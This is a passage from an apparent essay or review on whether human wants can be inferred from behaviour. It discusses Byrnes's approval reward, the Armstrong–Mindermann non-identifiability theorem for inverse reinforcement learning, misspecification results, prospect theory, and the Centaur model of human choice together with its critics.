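where r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference that o makes, in the person's own opinion, to the expected value of some further matter xᵢ.

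His example is a woman called Miriam who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks the vaccine will reduce her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The impact is −5 − (−20) = 15. If the injection is worth −2 because it hurts, being vaccinated is worth 13 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, the impact is zero and another injection is worth −2. A machine that had recorded only that Miriam likes being vaccinated would still offer her injections.

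Inferring people's motives from their actions is less reliable than predicting their actions from their motives. Miriam's flu vaccination suggests that she wants to avoid flu, but she might need a certificate for her job. An observer would have to know more about her to tell which explanation is right.

De Font-Reaulx says that a utility function cannot represent Miriam valuing one thing because of another. This is true of a function that only assigns a number to each option. But an expected utility theorist could assign utilities to flu and sore arms, combine them with Miriam's beliefs about the vaccine, and arrive at the same 13. The argument therefore supports a more detailed single-optimiser model at least as much as an alternative to one.

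The formula also covers only means and ends. Edelman and colleagues mention a person who values her family as part of a flourishing life, not as a means to one. Keeping a promise is likewise an example of being trustworthy, whatever else it may cause. De Font-Reaulx reports no experiment, and the formula doesn't settle the question he ends with, which is whether a machine should act on what an option is worth by a person's own beliefs or on what it would be worth to her if she knew the facts. Suppose a smoker gets 5 units of enjoyment from a cigarette and believes the harm to her health is only −1. By her own beliefs, the cigarette is worth 4. But if the harm is really −20, the cigarette would be worth −15 to her once she knew the facts.

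### Byrnes on imagined approval

Frankfurt and Sen describe wants about wants without saying where those wants come from. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a theory of their origin. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that the usual models of agents fail to describe people, and he attributes the failure to their omission of a particular brain mechanism.

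The main effect of an agent's wanting cake is that it is more likely to get some, so an agent that likes cake should be glad to want it. What it wants to want will follow from its other wants. It should also try to keep its wants, since an agent that wants to cure cancer next year is more likely to succeed if it still wants to next month. People, by contrast, often want sweets and wish they didn't, and most of them expect their values to change as they grow older and think this is good.

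Byrnes tentatively expects that an agent with two conflicting wants, such as cake and health, would keep wanting both and divide its time between them, rather than wish that one of them would go away.

Byrnes thinks that people differ because their brains contain what he calls *Approval Reward*. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a signal that makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever led to it. He holds that the brain has innate rewards for things like eating when hungry, and that one of them responds to other people's feelings about us. If someone I admire pays attention to me and seems pleased, I get a reward. The reward generalises, so I get a weaker one just by imagining that they would be pleased.

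The smoker's reward system can respond to her thoughts, which other people can't read, so it can reward her for wanting what her friends and idols would admire her for wanting. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes imagines that he likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admired walkers and found reading embarrassing, he would think he really wanted to walk and was addicted to his book. If they admired readers, he would put his walks down to restlessness. Byrnes thinks most, but not all, of our desires about our own desires come from approval in this way.

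### Saving for a car

Byrnes applies this to someone who is saving money to buy a car in three months. Suppose that each week she gives up an evening out that is worth 4 units to her. On the usual account, she puts up with missing the evenings because the car is worth more to her, even after discounting for the delay. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely. The saver feels proud of her plan and tells her friends about her progress, or at least imagines telling them. If the pride is worth 6 units, saving is already more pleasant than going out that evening, by 2 units.

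The two accounts predict different things if her friends decide that cars are vulgar and her pride falls to 1 unit. Saving then makes each evening worse by 3, so on Byrnes's account she will probably lapse, however much she still wants the car. On the usual account, she should keep saving unless she wanted the car partly to impress her friends. If the dealer instead delays delivery by a month, the usual account predicts that she will become less keen to save, while Byrnes's predicts little change as long as she stays proud of the plan.

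Byrnes supports the example with everyday observations and reports no such experiment. He notes that when someone takes a highly paid job to give the money to charity, people tend to assume that the real motive is status. Byrnes thinks they find it hard to believe that anyone would start a long plan without some approval for the first step. But his claim that approval almost always motivates that step is difficult to test. If a woman secretly saves money to leave her husband, for example, we can always suppose that she is imagining a friend who would approve.

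Several parts of the account are conjecture about the brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says he believes that some brain regions learn during a person's life, while others, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain innate drives. He places Approval Reward in a circuit of cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and says these groups are hypothetical. Part of the circuit would register whether another person is a friend or an enemy, but as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would do this. He also guesses that people turn their attention to how they look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day.

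Other research also supports the link between pride and approval. Estrada, reporting on research published in 2018, quotes the psychologist Daniel Sznycer calling pride "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts that others value. His co-author Leda Cosmides adds that people can't just stumble about and find out afterwards what brings approval. This fits Byrnes's claim that we respond to approval we only imagine, but it is not evidence about the hypothalamus.

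Other researchers doubt that approval is the basic motive. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) describe a "sense of should", a feeling of obligation to do what others expect, but not for any reward, social or otherwise. They distinguish it from seeking a good reputation, because someone who wanted only a reputation would be content to *appear* to follow the rules. Byrnes can agree with that point, since the people he describes take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, published in Emotion Researcher, describes a third view, that the mind has a system specifically for learning norms, following them and punishing people who break them.

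Byrnes has trouble explaining how approval could have led people to start punishing each other. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and nobody would have learned to read it that way if nobody had ever punished anyone. Byrnes replied that punishment could begin with ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, they get angry because each is in the other's way. Everyone then learns that people get angry at what they think is bad, so getting angry at a liar becomes a way to show that you value honesty. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked out how the first step happens.

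### Whether a norm is just another preference

A defender of the single-optimiser model can reply to nearly everyone in this section that people who follow norms simply prefer to follow them. An example from Sen's work is a good test of this reply. A dinner guest likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. He takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. No ranking of the three slices fits both choices, because the first puts small above medium and the second puts them in the reverse order.

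The defender can let utility depend on both the slice the guest takes and the slices on offer. With five slices of different sizes, there are 26 possible selections of two or more, and 75 combinations of a selection and a slice from it. He could assign a utility to each combination, or he could give each slice a number for its size and subtract a large penalty for taking the biggest slice on offer. The second method needs only six numbers and fits the guest's choices from all 26 selections.

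A utility function can include norms. Edelman and colleagues concede that preferences can "technically" represent them, and the research on learning norms that they praise adds norms to utility functions. But the short version of such a function works for the guest only because the modeller already knew the norm and wrote it in.

Proponents of this view reply that a penalty for taking the biggest slice omits the point of the norm, which people use to extend it to new cases. A guest who understands that the point is to leave the best for others will also hesitate over the last of the wine, and may take the largest slice if everyone else has already eaten. The penalty doesn't apply to wine, and it stays the same after the others have finished.

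Suppose a modeller represents the smoker's promise to her sister by subtracting 20 units whenever she smokes a cigarette. This fits a record in which she has refused every cigarette since she made the promise. But it leaves open whether the penalty also applies to a cigar, to an e-cigarette, or to a cigarette smoked after her sister has released her from the promise. Each case has two possible answers, so eight versions of the penalty fit the record equally well. If we know that she made the promise because their father died of lung disease and her sister is afraid of losing her too, we can rule out six of them. The promise covers cigars and lapses if her sister releases her, but it remains doubtful whether it covers e-cigarettes.

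The defender can also put this into the utility function, by making the penalty depend on her sister's fears and on whether the promise is still in force. That function would extend to new cases as well as the reason does. I think the defender is right about what a utility function can represent, and Edelman and colleagues are right about what the modeller has to learn first. They report no test of whether thick models predict people's choices in new cases better than a utility function with well-chosen features does.

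### The promise as a commitment and as a wish for approval

On Sen's account, the smoker refuses the cigarette because she gave her word, and she might do so even if it made her evening worse in every respect. On Byrnes's account, refusing feels good at once because she imagines how pleased her sister would be. The two accounts lead to many of the same predictions. For example, if her sister moved abroad and could never find out, the smoker might still refuse, either because her promise still held or because she could still imagine her sister being pleased.

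On Byrnes's account, the smoker's loyalty could also shift if she came to admire different people. One reader of his essay reports deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional character. He began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and he calls the result "a mess". This is a single anecdote, but it is what we would expect if the desire for approval motivated people. Someone who thinks of the promise as a commitment would say that imagining a different audience gives the smoker no reason to break it.

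Her sister could help separate the two accounts by releasing the smoker from her promise but saying she would still be proud of her for abstaining. If the smoker had been refusing cigarettes only because of her promise, she should now be more likely to accept one. If she had been refusing because of her sister's approval, she should go on refusing about as often as before.

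## Whether behaviour can show what a person wants

Suppose the smoker's sister releases her from the promise, but the smoker still refuses cigarettes. We might infer that she wanted her sister's approval, or that she cared only about the promise and can't stop feeling bound by it. Both explanations fit her behaviour, because each combines a claim about what she wants with a claim about how well she acts on it.

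If we could tell what a person wants from her behaviour alone, we could check the single-optimiser model by calculating her utility function from her choices. If we can't, we need some other basis for choosing a model of her wants.

### One record, several explanations

Under the noisy-choice rule with β set at 1, a woman who smokes on 7 evenings in 10 prefers smoking by 0.85. That figure is correct only if noise is her only source of error. Suppose she also has a *present bias*, which gives extra weight to whatever she can have immediately, and it adds 1.5 to the value of the cigarette when she chooses. Her real preference is then 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, so she would rather abstain. Another observer might think she likes smoking even more than her choices suggest, but fear of disapproval holds her back.

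| Explanation | Preference for smoking | Bias towards smoking | Predicted evenings with a cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| Present bias | −0.65 | 1.5 | 70% |
| Fear of disapproval | 1.85 | −1 | 70% |

Observing her choices on ten thousand evenings would let us estimate the total of 0.85 almost exactly, but not how much of it comes from preference and how much from bias. She may also be unable to compare the two options, and Benavoli and colleagues showed that this can look like error.

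### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation, much as a utility function does for outcomes. A *planner* p is the rule, including any biases, that turns R into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could work out both R and p from behaviour.

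The observer's task is easiest if he already knows the person's policy π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation. A planner p and a reward function R together explain her policy if p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of some such explanation, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. This is a problem for a machine that has to act on her behalf, because whatever it does, there is some reward function by which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

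A planner that ignores what the person wants looks like a cheat, and the obvious way to exclude it is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their main result is that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

- *Indifferent*: R is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless.
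- *Perfectly rational*: R gives 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest number.
- *Perfectly anti-rational*: R gives −1 to whatever she would do and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest number.

The proof starts from the simplest pair (p, R) that explains her policy, π. Adding the short instruction "apply p to R" to a program that describes this pair gives a program that describes π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. If the program for the simplest pair is a million bits long and all the extra instructions take 200 bits, then no absurd pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits.

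Similarly, if a sensible pair of goals and planner explains the smoker's policy, so does a pair in which she wants the exact opposite and her planner works against whatever she wants. Reversing both parts takes only a short instruction, so the two pairs are about equally simple. Simplicity therefore gives an observer little reason to think that she pursues her goals rather than systematically thwarting them.

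Other measures of complexity don't seem to help. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because its planner saves time by never using R. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but it would still allow mixtures of them, such as one that treats a smoker as indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

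### What the theorem does not show

The theorem shows that the absurd pairs are close to the minimum length, but it doesn't rule out a shorter sensible pair. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a sensible pair only 20 bits shorter than the absurd ones would be about a million times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the claim that sensible pairs are considerably longer, which they state as a conjecture.

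Their arguments for the conjecture are informal but fairly persuasive. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would have to include such differences. It would also have to specify which behaviour counts as biased, and π does not determine that. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which of the Allais choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A sensible pair for the smoker therefore contains information about whoever is judging her as well as about her.

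The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short instructions for operations like reversing a sign, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

The theorem also leaves open whether there is a fact about what the smoker wants. A realist can say that there is one but her behaviour doesn't reveal it, while Steiner can say that there is no single answer. Every pair that fits predicts the same behaviour, so predictions are unaffected. The result is most awkward for people who think she has one utility function and makes errors, because they can't identify the errors from her behaviour alone.

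### How far a wrong planner misleads

In practice, an observer might accept a roughly correct planner if it gave roughly the right wants. Skalse and Abate investigate whether it does in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), classed an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not. The later paper measures the distance between the two functions, from 0 when they rank all policies in the same order to 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

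An error in β turns out to be harmless, because it changes only the size of the inferred preferences and not their direction.

Errors in the *discount rate* are much more serious. The discount rate here is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one period later. Even an observer with a correct model of the planner can't identify a unique reward function. Suppose we add 9 units to the smoker's reward for arriving at a party and subtract 10 when she leaves, one period later. If her discount rate is 0.9, the two changes cancel and her behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 theorem that behaviour leaves this kind of ambiguity however much data we have.

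The ambiguity doesn't matter if the discount rate is right, since all the reward functions that fit rank her options in the same order. With the wrong rate, the changes no longer cancel. For example, suppose a woman turns down a course that costs £905 now and will earn her £1,000 next year. At her own rate of 0.9, the money is worth £900 − £905 = −£5 to her. She would enjoy the course as much as an extra £3, so taking it is worth −£2 to her overall. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.91, which is wrong by one percentage point, calculates that the money is worth £910 − £905 = £5 to her, and wrongly infers that she dislikes the course enough to outweigh that £5.

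Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed rate differs even slightly from the true one, the error in the inferred reward function can reach about 0.5 on their scale. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about the effects of the person's actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that both results should apply to most models of behaviour.

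Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead an observer to confuse people who want opposite things. Under the noisy-choice rule, someone with a preference of 0.02 for smoking smokes 50.5 per cent of the time, and someone with an equal preference for abstaining smokes 49.5 per cent of the time, so an error of one percentage point could be enough. This matters less than the scale suggests, because the scale doesn't measure how strong preferences are, and neither person cares much.

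These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate add that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, but only if the true one is not among them. They leave open whether similar results hold for people who discount hyperbolically, as Ainslie thinks everyone does.

### Learning the planner from data

If guessing the planner is risky, perhaps a machine could learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work. A machine that instead assumed he overvalued immediate rewards might infer that he enjoyed writing late into the night, and delete the paper so he could write it again.

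Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the machine can't learn how a person plans without making some assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't distinguish someone who pursues her goals from someone who perfectly thwarts the opposite goals, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine is given her goals in some of the tasks.

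Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could infer what agents want by learning their biases. They used simulated agents that moved around small grids with good and bad squares. Some agents were overconfident, some short-sighted, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the machine used it to infer what they wanted. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the machine did better still with an exact planner that assumed a slightly wrong model of rationality, because the network could only approximate planning, and the resulting inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The researchers concluded that designers would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about biases.

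A person's bias can make her wants easier to infer if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whichever of two rewards it prefers, so an observer can't tell which one that is. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the one it prefers.

Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 assumes a planner and concentrates on calculating the reward function efficiently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that assume people maximise expected reward. One project it describes learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumption that people maximise expected reward is probably close enough to the truth for drivers, who seldom take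 a slow road against their better judgement.

Other recent papers state what they leave unsolved. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a convention to select one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen could come from a noisy maximiser of some reward function. If a person doesn't choose as a noisy maximiser would, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not match what she wants.

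The same problem arises when we model people as players in a game. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has to assume that some players choose almost optimally. Even then, a player's behaviour against one fixed strategy may not be enough to determine her reward function. If she has three possible actions, her behaviour gives at most two independent comparisons, which can't determine three unknown weights. The paper therefore aims for a reward function that leads to roughly the same responses as the true one.

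### What people say

The smoker says she wants to stop. But speaking is a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything she would say. Her words can help him only if he assumes that they are a better guide to what she wants than her other behaviour.

Suppose the observer starts by giving equal probability to the "noise only" and "present bias" explanations, and that a smoker who would rather abstain says so 95 per cent of the time. If smokers who would rather smoke claim to want to stop only 5 per cent of the time, the odds that a smoker who makes this claim wants to abstain are 19 to 1. If they make it 50 per cent of the time, because they want to please their friends, the odds are less than 2 to 1. The observer could try to estimate this rate from other smokers, but he would first have to know what those smokers wanted.

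What people say about their own values is also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the answers can depend on the order of the questions. A participant in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* suggests that even a person's considered life goals may depend on which moral arguments she has heard. Another participant hopes his own goals would end up close to what he now finds most important, whatever order he heard the arguments in.

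Relying on what people say favours the view that they act on reasons, since the smoker can explain the point of her promise far more easily than an observer could infer it from her refusals. But it still requires a judgement about error, because we have to decide which of her statements are mistaken instead of which of her choices are.

### Looking inside the head

People can do the same thing for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a full house of three kings and two tens, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. She calls, matching his bet so that they have to show their cards. She may want to win money and think that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has them.

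If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Reading the code would let us rule out explanations that we couldn't rule out from her behaviour alone. But this works only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and neurons have no such labels. To interpret a pattern of brain activity as a want, a neuroscientist has to connect it with something else, usually what the person does or says when it occurs.

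Evidence from the brain therefore favours the design stance, or a physical model if we can do without wants. It could make the indifferent planner very unlikely, for example by showing that changing how the brain represents a reward changes what the person chooses. But suppose one brain process makes the cigarette attractive and another makes the smoker regret it. Knowing exactly how both work would not establish which of them represents what she wants and which interferes with it.

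### Watching people in different situations

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that if a person always chose optimally, watching her in enough different environments would remove the ambiguities that matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers a person who chooses imperfectly because attention is costly, and who pays as much attention as is worthwhile. The paper derives inequalities that her choices across several environments satisfy exactly when they fit this model. Her choices can fail this test, so the model can be ruled out. If they pass, the inequalities give a range of possible utilities and attention costs rather than a single combination.

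Varying the situation can also help with the smoker. Suppose her friend asks her the day before each party whether he should bring her a cigarette, and her answer is binding. If present bias explains her behaviour, deciding a day ahead should remove the bias, and with her preference of −0.65 she should say yes about 34 per cent of the time. If noise is the only source of error and her wants don't change, she should say yes 70 per cent of the time.

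If she says yes 34 per cent of the time, the "noise only" explanation is hard to defend. But another observer can still say that she really prefers smoking by 0.85, and that the day before a party she underestimates by 1.5 how much she will enjoy it. Ainslie would say that her earlier and later selves want different things and that neither is mistaken. We can learn a lot from the experiment about when she will smoke, but we would have to decide separately which of the two occasions reveals what she wants.

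Observing a person in many situations favours the single-optimiser model if the same utility function and planner keep predicting the person's behaviour, and the other views if the observer has to keep adjusting them. This test assumes that the person stays the same across situations. Shah and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people plan the same way in variations of one task, but not across very different tasks, for which they may have special rules of thumb.

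### Stating the assumptions openly

People routinely judge one another to be irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn by observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because these assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational and which wants are likely. Examples are "people usually do things that are reasonable for achieving their goals" and "trust what someone says when she is calm". They hope a few such assumptions will be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

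Armstrong later proposed a more detailed scheme, which Steiner discusses in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*. The scheme starts with *partial preferences*, simple comparisons such as "A is better than B", each tied to the mental model the person was using when she made it. A machine would sort these by level, with meta-preferences above ordinary ones, and combine them from the top down into one utility function. The result looks like a single-optimiser model, but much of its content depends on the rules for combining the preferences.

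Steiner argues that the data cannot supply such rules. Any set of examples can be extended to new cases in many ways, so the machine's designers must provide the information that selects one. A commenter suggested an easier method, in which the machine finds cases where the plausible extensions differ and asks people about them. Steiner replied that people give contradictory answers about unfamiliar cases, often after far too little thought.

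Stating the assumptions openly fits both Steiner's view that no model of a person is privileged and the view that people act on shared norms. It too moves the problem rather than solving it, but it lets people argue about the assumptions. The smoker can object to a rule that treats her cravings as errors, whereas she might never discover a bias term hidden in a program. If she and her sister disagree about the rule, someone still has to decide whose judgement counts.

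A machine could also avoid committing to one explanation. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a person is imperfectly rational, a machine will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. Suppose the household assistant gives probability q to the "noise only" explanation and 1 − q to "present bias". A cigarette's expected value to her is then 0.85q − 0.65(1 − q), which is positive if q is above about 43 per cent. An assistant that had to act on its own estimate would therefore buy cigarettes if q were 50 per cent but not if it were 40. Both explanations predict that she smokes on 70 per cent of evenings, so watching more evenings would never change q.

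## Which models predict people, and whether the brain has one scale of value

The household assistant doesn't need to know whether the smoker wants cigarettes in order to forecast how often she will smoke. Researchers who only need forecasts can compare models without deciding what people want, by testing each one on choices they didn't use to fit it. Neuroscientists can also look in the brain for the single scale of value that the single-optimiser model seems to describe.

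### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *prospect theory* in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles, and revised it in 1992. It changes expected utility theory in two ways. A *value function* v applies to gains and losses from a reference point, often what the person has now, instead of to her total wealth. A *weighting function* w replaces each probability with a decision weight. Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimates for a typical participant were

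v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses,

w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61) for gains,

with a similar weighting function for losses. A gain of $100 then has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 a value of −129.5, so most people should refuse to bet $100 on the toss of a coin. A 1 per cent chance of a prize gets a weight of 5.5 per cent, which helps to explain why people buy lottery tickets. Lowering the chance from 100 to 99 per cent reduces the weight by about 9 percentage points, but lowering it from 34 to 33 per cent reduces it by only half a point. With these numbers, the theory predicts both of the common Allais choices.

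Someone who follows prospect theory still maximises one quantity, but the quantity depends on her reference point. If an employee expected a $500 bonus and gets $300, she may treat it as a $200 loss, with a value of −238. A colleague who expected nothing may treat the same $300 as a gain, with a value of 151. The formulas don't determine the reference point, so the modeller has to supply it.

### How much is there to predict?

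A model can predict badly because it is a bad model or because the behaviour is mostly random. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan separate these possibilities in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). They define a model's *completeness* as

(naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

Suppose a naive rule has an average error of 100, prospect theory has an error of 15, and no model could get below 10. Prospect theory then reduces the error by 85 out of a possible 90, so it is 94 per cent complete. When many people answer the same questions, researchers can estimate the lowest possible error by predicting the average answer to each question, because no model that uses only the question can do better.

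Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory captured about 95 per cent of the predictable variation in how much guaranteed money people thought a simple lottery was worth. Three of them had earlier found that existing models of how people make up "random" sequences of heads and tails captured only about 15 per cent. This measure, called completeness, doesn't show how much a model rules out. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang later fitted economic models to artificial data and found that some with only a few parameters could fit very many patterns, including ones that people don't produce.

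A high score also tells us only about what the data can test. The first study presented lotteries one at a time, so the score couldn't show whether a lottery's value changes when the alternative changes.

### Networks that learn the theory

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues investigated this in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They collected choices between pairs of gambles and trained neural networks on them, with different restrictions on what each network could learn:

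- One had to follow expected utility theory but could learn any utility function.
- Another could also learn any weighting function, as in prospect theory.
- A third could give each gamble any score at all, provided that the score didn't depend on the other gamble.
- A fourth could use everything about both gambles together.

Oh and Gobet (2026) report in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that networks trained on about 13,000 problems captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The restricted networks learned a value function much like Kahneman and Tversky's. But the fourth network predicted choices clearly better than the third, so people seem to value a gamble differently depending on what they compare it with.

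This is hard to explain with the single-optimiser model, because the third network could have learned any way of scoring each gamble separately, including any utility or weighting function. A defender can reply that each gamble has a fixed value but the comparison affects which features people notice. Peterson and colleagues' final model is compatible with this reply. It has two value functions and two weighting functions, and a network sets how much each contributes for a given pair of gambles. It predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network, and people can still read the functions it learned.

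### Centaur

Prospect theory covers choices between gambles but not how people learn, plan or remember. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behaviour in all these areas with one model, Centaur. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and *fine-tuned* it, meaning that they continued its training on new data. The data, called Psych-101, consisted of transcripts of 160 psychological experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. The researchers kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, to predict only the participants' responses.

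They trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. We can convert their scores into the probability that each model typically (as a geometric mean) gave to the choice a participant actually made:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Older psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
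| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur did better than the older models in all but one of the experiments in the first row. In the second row, participants heard about magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the fourth, they answered logical reasoning problems based on a law school admission test, and Psych-101 contained no experiments on logical reasoning. Centaur's usual margin over the older models was about seven percentage points, which is large for psychology, but much of what people do remained unpredicted.

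Binz and colleagues also had Centaur simulate whole sessions by making its own choices. In a task that distinguishes planning from repeating whatever brought a reward, the simulated participants included planners, repeaters and mixtures of the two, as real participants do. In another test, Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 35 per cent for an artificial player with matched statistics. This suggests it had learned something specific to people.

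### Whether Centaur took a shortcut

Centaur receives a description of the task and the participant's earlier choices. A participant who has just pressed the left key five times may well press it again, whatever the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even without the task description. They also found that it did worse than those models on other tasks when it wasn't given the earlier choices.

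In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best, but replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur did not follow the order and still beat the specialised models on all four, though it did worse than with the real instructions. Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't understand instructions. But the real participants never received that order, and the transcripts showed them pressing other keys, so a good predictor of their choices should not have followed it either.

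Other critics complain that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and produce superhuman reaction times, as O'Grady (2025) describes in a news report for *Science*. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that matching what people do is no evidence of doing it in the same way, just as aeroplanes and birds both fly but do so differently. They found that language models given information about the structure of a planning task, but not trained on it, fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did.

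Centaur's developers have given only limited replies to criticism. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they hadn't answered questions about a critical study before the article was published. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), which calls Centaur a model of "behavior sans cognition", notes that they toned down their claim to have a unified model of cognition before publishing in *Nature*. The *Nature* paper treats turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers report that Centaur also improves on Llama by an average of 0.28 standard deviations in experiments outside Centaur's training data.

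Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut argument more thoroughly. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different kinds of information in 27 experiments. They measured how much of its advantage over random guessing each model kept, much as Fudenberg and colleagues measure completeness. When they removed the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than random guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models use the content of the experiments. The fall below chance weakens this conclusion slightly, since the models may also have failed because their training included no prompts with such vague wording.

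In the same study, model size mattered little on familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the researchers' reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. But on eighteen new experiments, only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model without fine-tuning. Learning from 160 experiments therefore helps much less when a new experiment differs from them.

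*BehaviorBench* (2026) tests models that learned from other kinds of behaviour. These include Socrates, which researchers fine-tuned on social surveys, and OSim-8B, which learned from conversations, role-play and social simulations.

Making a language model more rational doesn't seem to make it a better model of people. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared language models on Psych-201, a collection of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Models that companies had trained to reason towards correct answers predicted people slightly worse than the same models did before that training. They also report that adding details such as a participant's age, nationality and education hardly improved predictions of what that person would do.

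### What a predictor without wants would show

Centaur was not designed to contain wants, beliefs or players. If such a model predicts best, forecasters have a good reason to use it, but they can't use its forecasts to separate the smoker's preferences from her biases either.

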